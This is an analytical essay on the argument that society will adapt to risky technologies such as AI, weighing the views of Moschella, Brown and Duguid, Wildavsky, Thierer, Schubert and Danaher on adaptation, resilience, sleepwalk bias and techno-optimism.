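# The assumption that society will adapt, in debates over the risks of transformative technology

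## What people mean when they say society will adapt

The adaptation argument is a common reply to warnings that a powerful new technology will do great harm. People who make it say that society has adjusted to every earlier invention, often after just as much alarm, and will adjust to this one too, so the danger is small or at least manageable. Such debates are about as old as industry. Weavers who called themselves Luddites smashed textile machinery in 1811, and in 1962 President Kennedy described full employment under automation as the major domestic challenge of the decade. Thomas Beck, a former human resources executive, recalls both episodes in The Washington Times (2026) as alarms that proved overstated. Today the debate is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), and the predicted harms range from lost office jobs to human extinction.

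David Moschella's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* is a compact recent statement of the view that society will adapt. He wrote the essay in September 2025 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington. Moschella accepts that AI's risks are real, and lists deepfakes, control by rogue actors and the unintended consequences of autonomous systems. But for the foreseeable future, he expects people to manage these risks as they managed those of every important earlier technology, "through evolving rules, practices, and system refinements". Most of the essay argues against the idea that AI is a technology like no other. Moschella points out that AI's core ideas go back to the 1930s and 1940s, and that the recent leap came from more data, more processing power and cheap cloud computing. He concludes that the case for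 stringent regulation fails.

*Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they’ve always been*, a column from about 2018 in the London business newspaper City AM, argues that the fear of innovation has "never once proved correct". Its examples are the gig mills that Parliament banned in the sixteenth century, the Luddites, electronic share trading and the "digital divide". When a professor objected that nobody can prove things will always turn out well, the columnist replied that so far they always have. The column answers the claim that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons by arguing that computers will improve over decades, which leaves "ample time" to learn how to avoid catastrophe. In Townhall's *Free AI* (2026), the television journalist John Stossel made a similar reply to protesters who fear that AI will kill everyone, quoting the policy writer Adam Thierer on technology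 as "a friend of humanity".

Writers at pro-innovation and free-market think tanks often argue that society will adapt. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), a commentary for the Cato Institute, offers history as a guide to AI. Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI dispute the argument, as do some commentators. In *No fear of the future*, Sharma (2026) describes AI as unlike any earlier technology and sees "remarkable complacency" about it.

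### Adaptation, restriction at source and resilience

Adaptation, in this debate, means changes in behaviour, institutions, law or infrastructure that reduce the harm from a technology, taking its capabilities and spread as given. This definition follows Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which concerns AI systems that approach or exceed human ability. They contrast adaptation with capability-modifying interventions, or restriction at source, which change the capabilities developers build or who gets access to them. If a criminal uses an AI system to write fraudulent emails to a company's staff, the developer can restrict at source by training the system to refuse such requests, and the company can adapt by training its staff to spot the emails.

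Climate policy has long made the same division, as Bernardi and colleagues note. Mitigation reduces carbon dioxide emissions, while adaptation adjusts society to the warming that happens anyway. They cite an estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation. The comparison is imperfect because nobody wants carbon dioxide in the air for its own sake, whereas a technology's dangerous capabilities are often useful too. For example, an AI system without knowledge of virology is less helpful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists.

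The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, set out two finer distinctions in 2001 in *Adaptation Characteristics and Processes*. Adaptation is spontaneous when people adjust as a matter of course, without direction from a public agency, and deliberate when somebody plans it. It is reactive when it follows the first harm and proactive when it comes earlier. On the IPCC's account, spontaneous adaptation is always reactive, while deliberate adaptation can be either. Pedestrians who grow wary of cars adapt spontaneously, and a government that sets speed limits after a series of deaths adapts deliberately but still reactively.

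The statements above mostly rely on reactive adaptation. The rules Moschella describes are deliberate, but because they evolve, they respond to experience. The City AM columnist trusts "modern societies and markets" to adjust, which is mostly spontaneous. Anticipation, which means acting against a harm before it occurs, appears only in the column's last lines, where the columnist mentions "ample time" but does not describe what anyone would do with it.

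Resilience is a society's capacity to adapt, and to recover when harm occurs. Scholars use the word in different ways. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which proposes a way to measure resilience to advanced AI, acknowledges this disagreement and treats vulnerability, a society's propensity to suffer harm, separately. A country with competent courts, good hospitals and spare money is resilient even before anything has gone wrong or it has adapted to anything in particular.

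### A forecast, a verdict and a recommendation

The sentence "society will adapt" can express three claims. The first is a forecast that people will respond to the technology and its harms. The second is a verdict that the risk is therefore small, or needs no special precaution. The third is a recommendation that governments and companies invest in adaptation. The adaptation argument infers the verdict from the forecast.

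Beck mostly keeps to the forecast. Writing about jobs, he expects that "society and the economy will adapt, as they always have". Higgins (2026), in *Don't Panic*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, combines the forecast with the verdict. He tells readers to expect the economy to adapt to AI as it did to previous innovations, and calls worries about job losses "probably overblown". Yet he grants in the same passage that workers "who cannot adapt to these changes will be left behind", and his own example shows how long an adjustment can take. US car manufacturers employed 1 million people in 1979 and 770,000 in 1982, and employment did not return to about 1 million until 1998. Higgins blames recession, foreign competition and Detroit's slowness to automate. The industry did recover, but a worker who lost a job there at 45 in 1980 was 63 by 1998. The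 forecast was right, but whether the harm was small depends on whose harm one counts and over how many years.

The forecast that society will adapt does not imply that the remaining harm will be small. Let *H* be the harm a technology would do if nobody responded, and *r* the share of that harm that adaptation removes, so that (1 − *r*)*H* remains. The forecast amounts to the claim that *r* is greater than zero, but the size of the remaining harm depends on *H* as much as on *r*. If adaptation removed nine tenths of the harm, which would be a remarkable success, a technology that would have killed 10,000 people would still kill 1,000, and one that would have killed 100 million would still kill 10 million.

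*r* is also unlikely to stay the same as *H* grows. Climate provides useful evidence, because societies have adapted to weather for centuries. In *Adaptation, Sustainable Development, and Equity*, part of the same 2001 assessment, the IPCC found most sectors and regions reasonably adaptable to changes in average conditions, particularly gradual ones. But losses from extremes were substantial and in some sectors rising, which the IPCC took as a sign that spontaneous adaptation had not been enough. It calls the band of variation that a system has evolved to absorb the "coping range", and most of the serious damage lies outside it. Some measures that work within this range, such as levees and dams, can increase vulnerability to the most extreme events. The current IPCC *Glossary* also distinguishes a "hard" limit to adaptation, where no adaptive action can avoid an intolerable risk, from a "soft"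 one, where options may exist but are not yet available.

So the IPCC accepts the forecast and rejects the verdict. It also makes the recommendation, since it holds that planned, anticipatory adaptation can avoid many of the costs of waiting and reacting. These positions are consistent. The verdict fits less well with the recommendation, because someone who thinks enough adaptation will happen unprompted has little reason to pay for more. Bernardi and colleagues make their recommendation because they expect only some adaptation to happen by default.

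The same separation appears among people who think AI resembles earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, class AI with electricity and the internet, and reject both utopian and dystopian pictures of it as a separate, superintelligent species. Thompson (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence normal?*, says they expect AI's effects to fit "inside the grooves dug by previous generations of technology". They nevertheless recommend action, with resilience as their main approach to catastrophic risk. It is hard to tell at present how much such action would achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by more than a hundred experts from over thirty countries, found that many resilience measures for AI were at an early stage or had not been systematically evaluated.

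### The argument in numbered steps

Few of its users set the adaptation argument out in full. A version that does justice to the statements above would run:

1. People feared earlier powerful technologies, and society coped with them.
2. The new technology is similar to the earlier ones in the relevant ways.
3. Its harms will be visible early, will come slowly enough for people to respond, and will be recoverable.
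4. Therefore the new technology needs no special precaution.

The historical premise looks the safest, but a defender still needs three things. The first is a list of technologies that weren't selected because they turned out well. The second is a standard for "coped", which is not trivial to set, as the car workers show. The third is an account of how society coped, because any cases where it did so through bans, licences or treaties support precaution. The fears on the City AM list are also nearly all about jobs and inequality. A long run of false alarms about unemployment is good evidence about the next such alarm, but rather poor evidence about extinction.

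The list of precedents is much shorter if the new technology is transformative, meaning that it changes economic and social life on the scale of the industrial revolution. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) adopt this definition in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* and argue that looser uses of the word blur its meaning. They note that electricity and the internal combustion engine changed daily life in many ways, but that neither alone changed the nature of civilisation as the agricultural revolution did. By that measure the only two precedents are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which excludes the cars, looms and websites cited in most versions of the argument. Moschella doubts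 that AI will match even electricity, so he can consistently cite such examples, but his reassurance then depends on a prediction about how powerful AI will become.

A defender of the similarity premise has to say which features of past technologies allowed society to cope, and then show that the new one has them. Moschella's evidence is mainly that AI's ideas have a long pedigree, but that does not settle how fast the effects arrive. The physics behind nuclear weapons also took decades, and the weapons changed relations between the great powers within a few years of their first use. Sharma identifies a relevant difference when he argues that steam, electricity and information technology all raised the rewards of moderately skilled office work, while AI threatens to push those workers out altogether. Higgins also accepts that AI is different, calling it "unlike any that have come before",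 but he still expects the economy to adapt. If AI is that different, the historical record gives his prediction less support than he wants.

People who argue that society will adapt most often leave out the premise about timing and recovery, though the argument probably depends on it most. Supporting it requires estimating, for each harm, the time between the first clear sign and the worst effect, and how long institutions take to respond. The City AM columnist does provide something like this for self-driving lorries, noting that vehicles stay on the road for 15 years or more and that manufacturers would need years to raise production. But software can spread before an old fleet wears out, so the pace of replacing lorries doesn't support the column's claim of "ample time" against catastrophe. AI capabilities have since improved faster than many experts anticipated, according to the *International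 AI Safety Report 2026*.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that every transformative technology brings practically irreversible change, in the sense that no motivated group could undo it. Trying to do away with electricity now, for example, would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people, but nobody counts this dependence as a disaster caused by electricity. The premise that society will adapt has to exclude irreversible harm, after which a society cannot recover or learn from its mistake. The extreme case is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Reactive adaptation, whether spontaneous or deliberate, cannot help against extinction because nobody would be left to react. Only anticipation or restriction at source could help, so a defender who applies the argument to existential risk has to show either, on other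 grounds, that the catastrophe is very unlikely, or that lesser harms of the same kind will come first and give warning.

The conclusion is vaguer than it looks, because it doesn't say what "special" is being compared with. Moschella opposes stringent regulation, but in the same essay he counts on evolving rules to keep AI's risks manageable, so he already relies on some regulation. His disagreement with those who want more is therefore about how strict the rules should be and whether legislators should write them before or after harm occurs.

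## The case that people and institutions adjust to new technology

One of the best defences of the view that society adapts began as a reply to "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay that Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published in Wired in April 2000. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, above all because their products might copy themselves. Only states could afford to build nuclear weapons, he argued, but a few people with cheap equipment might one day release something that replicates and that nobody could call back. He saw "no plan, no control, no brakes", and suggested that scientists of good conscience refuse to work on the most dangerous technologies, which would be a voluntary form of restriction at source.

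John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, answered Joy the same month in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They agree that his three technologies deserve serious thought, but argue that he extrapolates from what a technology could do and leaves out the courts, markets, protest movements and professional networks that redirect technologies. They call this tunnel vision, and they find it in euphoric forecasts as often as in gloomy ones. They developed the argument at length in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001).

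Brown and Duguid's favourite example is household nuclear power. In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at Caltech, predicted that uranium-235 would soon heat and light the home and that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power the car. Langer admitted that nobody had worked any of this out, but called what remained "difficulties of detail". In 1974, experts were still forecasting some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century. When Brown and Duguid wrote, there were about 100. They attribute the gap to technical problems and cost, and also to environmental campaigners, worried neighbours, regulators and non-proliferation treaties, none of which appeared in Langer's forecast.

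Their contemporary example was genetically modified crops. In the late 1990s both enthusiasts and opponents expected agricultural biotechnology to spread across the world. Within a few years European campaigners had created legal and regulatory obstacles to it, Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds, and the grain company Archer Daniels Midland was turning away carloads that might contain StarLink, an engineered maize. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink and faced costs of hundreds of millions over contaminated crops. One disappointed supporter told the New York Times that food biotechnology was "dead". This forecast was also wrong, since American farmers went on to plant engineered varieties on most of their maize and soya fields.

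Both cases support the claim that forecasts made from the technology alone are unreliable, but they give less support to the adaptation argument. A typewriter-sized reactor would probably have failed on engineering grounds even if nobody had protested, so it is weak evidence that society can restrain a technology that works. The crops are better evidence, but bans, boycotts and regulators kept them out of fields and shops, which is closer to restriction at source than to adaptation. If society coped in these episodes, it did so by taking special precautions, which people who make the adaptation argument conclude are unnecessary.

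On self-replication, Brown and Duguid reply more specifically that anything that replicates needs a habitat, which people can alter. An Australasian seaweed spread over the sea floor off France and California because it had no predators there, but people can change a habitat in ways that rival seaweeds cannot. They have done so against disease with sanitary codes, and against computer viruses with network rules and, as a last resort, the off switch. Brown and Duguid add that artificial replicators would be fragile at first, able to copy themselves only under controlled conditions, so people would encounter them while they were still weak. This is an argument for a premise that most users of the adaptation argument leave out, that harms will appear early enough to be corrected. They concede that altering a habitat can do damage of its own, as the insecticide DDT did. Their reply is also weaker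 where people cannot do without the habitat, and they note how dependent rich societies have become on computer networks.

Brown and Duguid write that the ties between people, their environment and their technologies "do not guarantee humanity a secure future by any means", though they see in those ties the best hope of one. They ask for "radically new institutions" and for as much energy to go into building them as goes into the technology. Their models are the burst of American reform early in the twentieth century, which produced the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and the Urban League among much else, and the national and international bodies of the atomic age. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar demand about AI. Of prophecies like Joy's, Brown and Duguid write that society "must take the necessary action to prove them wrong". They predict that society will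 respond and recommend that it work hard at responding, but they do not conclude that the risk is small.

They do think Joy exaggerated, but much of their reassurance about robots and software rested on doubts about the technology. In 2001 they wrote that natural language processing and strong AI always seemed close but never arrived. Computer science was "still almost as far as it ever was" from a machine that could match a small child at learning, talking, everyday reasoning or getting on with others. Robots would remain a metaphor for society rather than a threat to it until they could, among other things, enter a debate, take a class, survive a committee meeting or join a union. They also cited a robotics conference at MIT in 2000 where experts, asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans, settled on zero.

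Brown and Duguid's doubts about AI have aged badly. More than a billion people now use AI systems, which converse fluently on almost any subject, argue either side of a debate, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The doubts about nanotechnology have held up better, since nobody has built a self-replicating machine that could survive outside a laboratory. Brown and Duguid judged the future of AI by the limits of the machines they knew, which is a version of the tunnel vision they found in Joy. They thought machines were handicapped by having no social life to learn from, and did not foresee that engineers would train models on the written record of people's social lives. This mistake undermines their sense of how far off the danger was, but not their point that society redirects technology.

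### Wildavsky on trial and error

Brown and Duguid show that people respond to dangerous technologies, but they don't show that waiting for the harm is better than preventing it. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued that waiting is often better, most fully in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He contrasts anticipation, which he pictures as the work of a central authority, with resilience, by which he means both a strategy of dealing with dangers as they appear and the capacity to do so.

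Wildavsky (1979) made the core of this case in *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He starts from the claim that people learn by making mistakes. In his view, critics of nuclear power wanted to replace trial and error with a rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error. The steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and they become safer because people use them, find the faults and fix them. If regulators forbid the first generation, engineers cannot learn from its faults when they build the second.

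Guarding against every possible harm also uses up money and skill that a society will need for dangers nobody foresaw, since far more harms are possible than ever occur. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that to anticipate well, a regulator must know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and which remedy will work without making things worse. Resilience requires much less foresight, but it needs a large stock of general resources such as wealth, knowledge and organisation. They quote an estimate by the writer Peter Huber that a 15 per cent rise in income does about as much for the safety of a 45-year-old factory worker as removing every hazard from the workplace.

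Precautions can also create hazards. Wildavsky and Nichols warn in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that the safety systems required by regulators may interfere with one another, so adding more of them does not necessarily make a reactor safer.

*Carrying the Fire*, a recent essay on Wildavsky's book, includes one of his illustrations of the value of wealth. An earthquake in Los Angeles in 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year killed thousands. But California had written earthquake rules into its building codes long before 1971. Its wealth had paid for some anticipation, so the comparison does not clearly favour either anticipation or resilience.

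Wildavsky attached conditions to his preference for resilience, and people who borrow the argument often drop them. According to the sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, Wildavsky prefers anticipation when people can predict the change and also know what to do about it. Otherwise, he wants more resilience and less anticipation. In the 1979 letter he says that a resilient energy policy would still guard against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils and leave the rest until they occurred. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, say that in a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover".

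Another condition comes from what Wildavsky calls the rule of sacrifice, which holds that the whole stays safe because its parts take risks. When one bank fails, for example, the others learn from it. But Wildavsky notes that this works only while the failure of one part is independent of the failure of its backups. If one error can bring down every part at once, there may be no survivors to learn from it.

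These conditions conflict in the kind of case that worried Joy, a new technology whose dangers nobody understands well but which might do irreversible harm. The test of predictability and knowledge favours resilience, because regulators would be guessing. The test of recoverability favours anticipation, because there may be no second try. Wildavsky argues in his letter that adding extra caution counts the badness of an outcome twice, since a risk assessment already multiplies it by its probability. That is fair when somebody has a usable estimate of the probability. If nobody does, the uncertainty gives no clear reason to wait either. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, compares the two approaches for threats of this sort and finds them about equally suitable.

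Short also accepts that some early risk-taking improves long-term safety, but thinks Wildavsky goes too far in inferring that new technologies must do more good than harm because society keeps getting safer. Many hazards are discovered through scientific study and monitoring, and governments that acted early deserve part of the credit for better public health. He also asks who is harmed by the errors. A net benefit for society will not reassure the people whose lives the trial damages, and companies with short-term interests do not reliably learn in the way Wildavsky's argument requires. So Wildavsky gives the adaptation argument its best reason for allowing a new technology by default, but he also says that this reason applies only to errors small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from.

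### Muddling through

Adam Thierer turned Wildavsky's preference into a policy rule. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) argues that governments should generally allow experiments with new technologies, and that anyone who wants to restrict them in advance should have to prove the case. Thierer says this is "not an absolutist position". Some precaution may be necessary, but its supporters must first show that the benefits exceed the costs. Otherwise "problems, if any develop, can be addressed later", which assumes that there will be time to respond and that society can recover from the harm.

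Thierer draws on the journalist Joel Garreau to explain why adapting later should be soon enough. Garreau's 2005 book *Radical Evolution* sorts visions of the future into three scenarios. In "Heaven", technology drives history, almost always for the better. In "Hell", people use it for extreme evil and humanity may not survive. "Prevail" gives more room to human choice, as people muddle through and use technologies for purposes their inventors did not intend. Garreau argues that solutions may be multiplying along with problems, so a forecaster who counts only the problems will always predict disaster. This resembles the complaint against Joy, though Garreau's version depends on solutions keeping pace with problems.

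Thierer describes muddling through as a process that happens in stages. People first resist a technology that offends settled habits, and critics predict ruin. People then shape norms around it through etiquette, education, mockery and pressure on companies. For example, the public mocked wearers of Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera, as "Glassholes". Where norms are too weak to deal with a serious harm, the law supplies a remedy. Finally the technology becomes ordinary, and the process starts again with the next one.

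Thierer uses photography as his example. In the late nineteenth century, strangers could for the first time photograph people without their permission, and perhaps without their noticing. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained in the Harvard Law Review that instantaneous photographs and newspapers had invaded "the sacred precincts of private and domestic life". People still got used to cameras fairly quickly, and they developed rules of politeness about when not to use them. Smartphones and private drones have since raised similar concerns, and Thierer expects the process of adjustment never to end.

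Thierer gives too little attention to the law's part in this story. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against a young woman whose portrait a milling company had printed on its flour advertisements without asking her. The public outcry led the state legislature to pass a privacy statute the following year, and other states came to recognise a right of privacy, with the 1890 article as their starting point. Society did adjust to the camera, partly because two alarmed lawyers, whom Thierer places in the fearful opening stage, had drafted much of the remedy.

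Photography supports the historical premise well, though, as the critic Michael Sacasas has argued to Thierer, getting used to a change does not prove it harmless. It supports the premise about timing only for harms that people can recover from. Thirteen years passed between the article and the statute, and in that time an intrusive photograph could humiliate someone but could not spread so far that the harm was irreparable. Thierer concedes that muddling through can be thoroughly unpleasant, but he treats this as something people recover from, as they did with cameras.

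*Law Proofing the Future*, a January 2026 law article by Gregory Dickinson, applies the same reasoning to legislation. In Dickinson's account, people from the printing press to ChatGPT have marveled at inventions, then feared them, then regulated them. He thinks the regulation is usually a mistake, because legislators cannot know where a technology is going, the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and agencies find their own rules too cumbersome to update. His recent example is a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

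Dickinson would rely on general law that is much older than these technologies, such as contract law, criminal law and tort law, which lets injured people sue. "Fraud is still fraud," he writes, whatever tool the fraudster uses. Because courts can apply old principles to new facts case by case, he thinks legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

His argument depends mostly on the premise that new technology resembles old in the ways that matter, and for fraud it plausibly does. But adaptation through the courts requires an injury that has already happened, a living claimant, an identifiable defendant who can pay, and evidence linking the defendant to the injury. Short, writing about an earlier round of the same debate, noted that American tort law had done little to deter companies from causing latent injuries, which appear long after exposure. General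 law therefore works well against deepfake fraud but poorly against harms that are slow to surface, hard to trace or too large for any defendant to compensate.

### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert argues that people often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a bad outcome, and so predict that society will sleepwalk into it. He calls this "sleepwalk bias", and everyone discussed so far sees some version of it in predictions of disaster. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off revolution, forecasts that natural resources would run out, and the Y2K bug, which threatened older computers that stored years as two digits and could not handle the year 2000. He says most of these cases might have ended in catastrophe if people had not acted.

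Schubert suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it, which Brown and Duguid also blame for tunnel vision. The second is that people confuse forecasts with warnings. A warning estimates the harm if nobody responds, which is *H* in the notation used earlier. A forecast is a best guess that allows for people's response, so it estimates the harm that remains, (1 − *r*)*H*. Someone who mistakes a warning for a forecast will find it too pessimistic, and may later call it a false alarm even though people reduced the harm by heeding it.

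Brown and Duguid treat Malthus as the classic example of tunnel vision. He calculated that by 2000 population would have multiplied 256-fold and food only ninefold, but population actually grew about sixfold. One of Schubert's readers replied that Malthus was describing what would follow if population grew without limit, and that he did not think it had to. On that reading, Malthus was giving a warning, and critics have faulted him for a prediction he never made. Brown and Duguid also blame his arithmetic for helping to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century, and they use the case to show that overestimating a threat can be as damaging as underestimating it.

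The same confusion surrounds *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI companies build superhuman systems within a few years. Its authors present it as a forecast but say they hope it will not come true. In *The future is constructed, not predicted*, a conversation about the scenario published by Reboot, one participant asks why they would make the outcome look inevitable if they want people to prevent it.

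One possible reason people adjust is that forecasts of disaster move them more than conditional warnings do. Schubert points out that everybody knows some action will be taken, so people can easily dismiss a warning that "disaster will follow if nobody acts." A forecast that allows for people's likely responses and still gives a high probability of disaster is much more alarming. It may also prompt the action that makes it wrong, which is why Brown and Duguid had already called the prophecies of Malthus, H. G. Wells and Joy "self-unfulfilling."

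Suppose a disaster has a 50 per cent chance of happening if forecasters announce no risk, and that people respond to every 10 points of announced risk by removing 4 points of the real risk. If forecasters announce 50 per cent, the real chance falls to 30, and they look alarmist. If they announce 10 per cent, the real chance is 46, and they look complacent. The only figure that stays right once announced is about 36 per cent, the solution of *p* = 0.5 − 0.4*p*. A comment on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blog post that builds on Schubert's, notes that such a figure exists whenever the real chance varies smoothly with the announced one. It may not exist when forecasters must answer yes or no.

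The post recommends conditional predictions. Forecasters would give one probability of disaster if governments and companies do little, and another if they respond in a specified way. People could then take the warning seriously without misreading the forecast, and the difference between the two figures would show decision-makers how much their choices matter. Well-informed people might also disagree so widely about the risks of AI because some assume strict regulation and others assume none.

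Schubert calls sleepwalk bias a "pro tanto" reason to worry less, meaning that it counts for something but other reasons can outweigh it. He says that people who study existential risk may share the bias, or may have thought about it enough to overcorrect. He also warns that it would be dangerous to relax because of the bias, given how much is at stake, and writes that "if pessimistic predictions may be self-defeating, so may optimistic predictions." In the example above, the forecasters who announced 10 per cent left the world facing almost the full risk. The claim that society will adapt is also an optimistic prediction, and the more widely people believe it, the less reason they have to adapt.

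The cartoonist Scott Adams takes a stronger view, which Schubert declines to endorse. Under Adams's "law of slow moving disasters", humanity always finds a way to avoid such a disaster when it can see it coming. His examples are Malthus's famine, nuclear war, the exhaustion of oil and the American national debt. One reader of Schubert's post objected that the Cold War ended in a way that surprised nearly everyone, after several close brushes with a launch, so it was hardly a case of seeing a disaster and avoiding it. Another asked how many of Adams's examples had been real disasters in the making. A third named climate change as a slow disaster that people did see and have not avoided. Neither Adams nor Schubert offers a fair sample of past warnings, true and false, and without one nobody can tell how common the bias is.

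Other readers supplied cases in which observers trusted someone to act and nobody did enough. Diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War. Private traders before 2008 assumed that the authorities had tamed financial crises. In response Schubert added a list of circumstances that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
- People cannot easily observe it coming, or cannot tell whether it will happen at all.
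- They can observe it, but more immediate concerns crowd it out, especially for voters.
- Conflicts get in the way, or each party hopes that others will bear the cost.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than it first looked.

Schubert suspects that people pay too little attention to these differences and expect about as much sleepwalking everywhere, which would make them too gloomy about most dangers and too relaxed about a few. He lists climate change twice, because it lacks urgency for voters and because people are tempted to leave the cost to others. He names the financial crisis and "possibly" artificial general intelligence among the catastrophes that people may fail to see coming.

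## How techno-optimism relies on adaptation

People who say that society will adapt are usually optimists about technology, and critics often treat the two views as one. In his 2022 paper *Techno-optimism: an Analysis, an Evaluation and a Modest Defence*, the philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that the good prevails over the bad. Jonny Thomson, summarising the paper in Freethink's *How to be a techno-optimist*, explains that the stance can be weak or strong, depending on how far the optimist thinks the good prevails. Optimism about the future is harder to defend than optimism about the present, because nobody can collect data on the technology of the next century.

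Danaher's template for defending the stance, which Kinch reproduces in *This is why we should all be techne-optimists*, has four premises:

1. Facts: certain things are probably true now, or probably will be.
2. Values: there are agreed criteria for judging whether the good prevails.
3. Evaluation: by those criteria, the facts show that the good probably prevails over the bad.
4. Technology: technology probably plays a key role in this.

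Danaher discusses five critiques of the case for techno-optimism. The values critique is that optimists choose contestable measures of a good life, such as disposable income or a wider choice of consumer goods. The treadmill critique is that people get used to each improvement, so technology never leaves them better off for long. Danaher answers that some gains, including longer lives and less absolute poverty, do not fade.

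According to the sustainability critique, optimism depends on economic growth, which uses up finite resources. Danaher replies that technology needs less material as it improves. A drinks can contained 85 grams of aluminium in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. But the total aluminium used for cans fell only if the number of cans grew less than about 6.7-fold over that period.

The irrationality critique is that optimism comes from temperament rather than evidence. The same criticism can be made of pessimists. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on predictions about AI, cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed the disagreement to disposition and his own fear of existential risk to being "mildly depressed". Finally, the insufficiency critique is that technology cannot make the good prevail on its own, because people also need institutions to choose and direct it.

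Danaher concludes that strong techno-optimism is hard to justify, and defends a modest version that rests on human agency. People can build institutions that produce and select good technologies, and if they act sensibly on that belief, the good becomes more likely to prevail. Schubert warned that predictions of disaster can defeat themselves by prompting action. Danaher's modest optimism can instead help to make itself true, but only if the people who hold it build those institutions.

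Peter Königs, another philosopher, objects to the definition. He argues that someone who firmly believes technology will make the world much better is a techno-optimist, even if she has never considered whether good outweighs bad in the world as a whole. The definition fits single technologies even less well, since people who are hopeful about the gene-editing tool CRISPR do not expect it to determine whether good outweighs bad overall. Königs thinks techno-optimism matters because people want to know whether to speed technology up or hold it back, and for that they only need to know whether it will make things better or worse.

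Königs would ask which outcomes people think possible, how likely each one is, and how good or bad. Optimists about a technology think these prospects favourable enough to prefer its arrival to the status quo. In one of his examples, a technology has about an 80 per cent chance of doing good on balance and a 20 per cent chance of wiping out humankind. Someone who accepts these odds thinks the technology will probably turn out well, but Königs counts them as a pessimist. He leaves open how small the chance of extinction must be before people should welcome the technology.

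Königs also thinks it would be ad hoc to keep Danaher's definition for technology as a whole and use a different one for single inventions. But these are different questions and may well need different tests. Danaher's definition suits sweeping claims about civilisation. Saying that society will probably adapt describes only the most likely outcome, whereas Königs's test makes the optimist count unlikely disasters too, which makes it more useful for deciding what to do about AI.

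### Where adaptation enters the argument

When optimists apply Danaher's facts premise to the future, they make an assumption about adaptation. The harm people will suffer depends on how they respond, so the relevant figure is (1 − *r*)*H*, the harm that remains after adaptation, rather than *H*. Optimists who don't say how large *r* is, or why, have stated only part of the premise. The technology premise often adds the assumption that new inventions will repair the damage done by old ones.

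The evaluation premise only compares benefits with the remaining harm. The value premise raises a different issue, because the treadmill critique concerns psychological adaptation. People who get used to a loss complain about it less but are no safer, so this kind of adaptation doesn't raise *r*.

Someone can expect society to adapt to a technology without being an optimist about it, because the harm that remains may still outweigh the benefits. Suppose a technology brings benefits worth 50 and would do harm worth 1,000 if nobody responded. If adaptation removed 90 per cent of the harm, 100 would remain, which is twice the benefit. Rich countries adapted to cigarettes with warning labels, smoke-free buildings and help for people who want to quit, and smoking rates fell a long way, but hardly anyone concludes that the cigarette was a good invention.

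An optimist may also expect very little adaptation to happen unprompted, but still think a technology is worth having because people can make it safe if they work at it. Marc Andreessen, Jason Crawford, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Altman all expect technology to improve the world enormously, but each has a different account of what happens to the risks.

### Andreessen and Crawford

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen, a cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, writes that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology created it. In the notation above, *r* eventually reaches 1 for every material harm. His evidence is a list of seven problems and the inventions that addressed them, such as electric lighting for darkness and vaccines for pandemics. The others are starvation, cold, heat, isolation and poverty. Technology caused none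 of these problems, so the list doesn't support his claim about problems that technology creates, which is the half that matters most for the risks of new technology.

He does address environmental damage, noting that carbon emissions per person in the United States are lower than they were 100 years ago. But the country's population has roughly tripled since then, and the climate responds to total emissions. His list also leaves out how long the solutions took. Covid-19 vaccines arrived within a year of the virus's discovery, which was extraordinarily fast, but well over a million people had already died.

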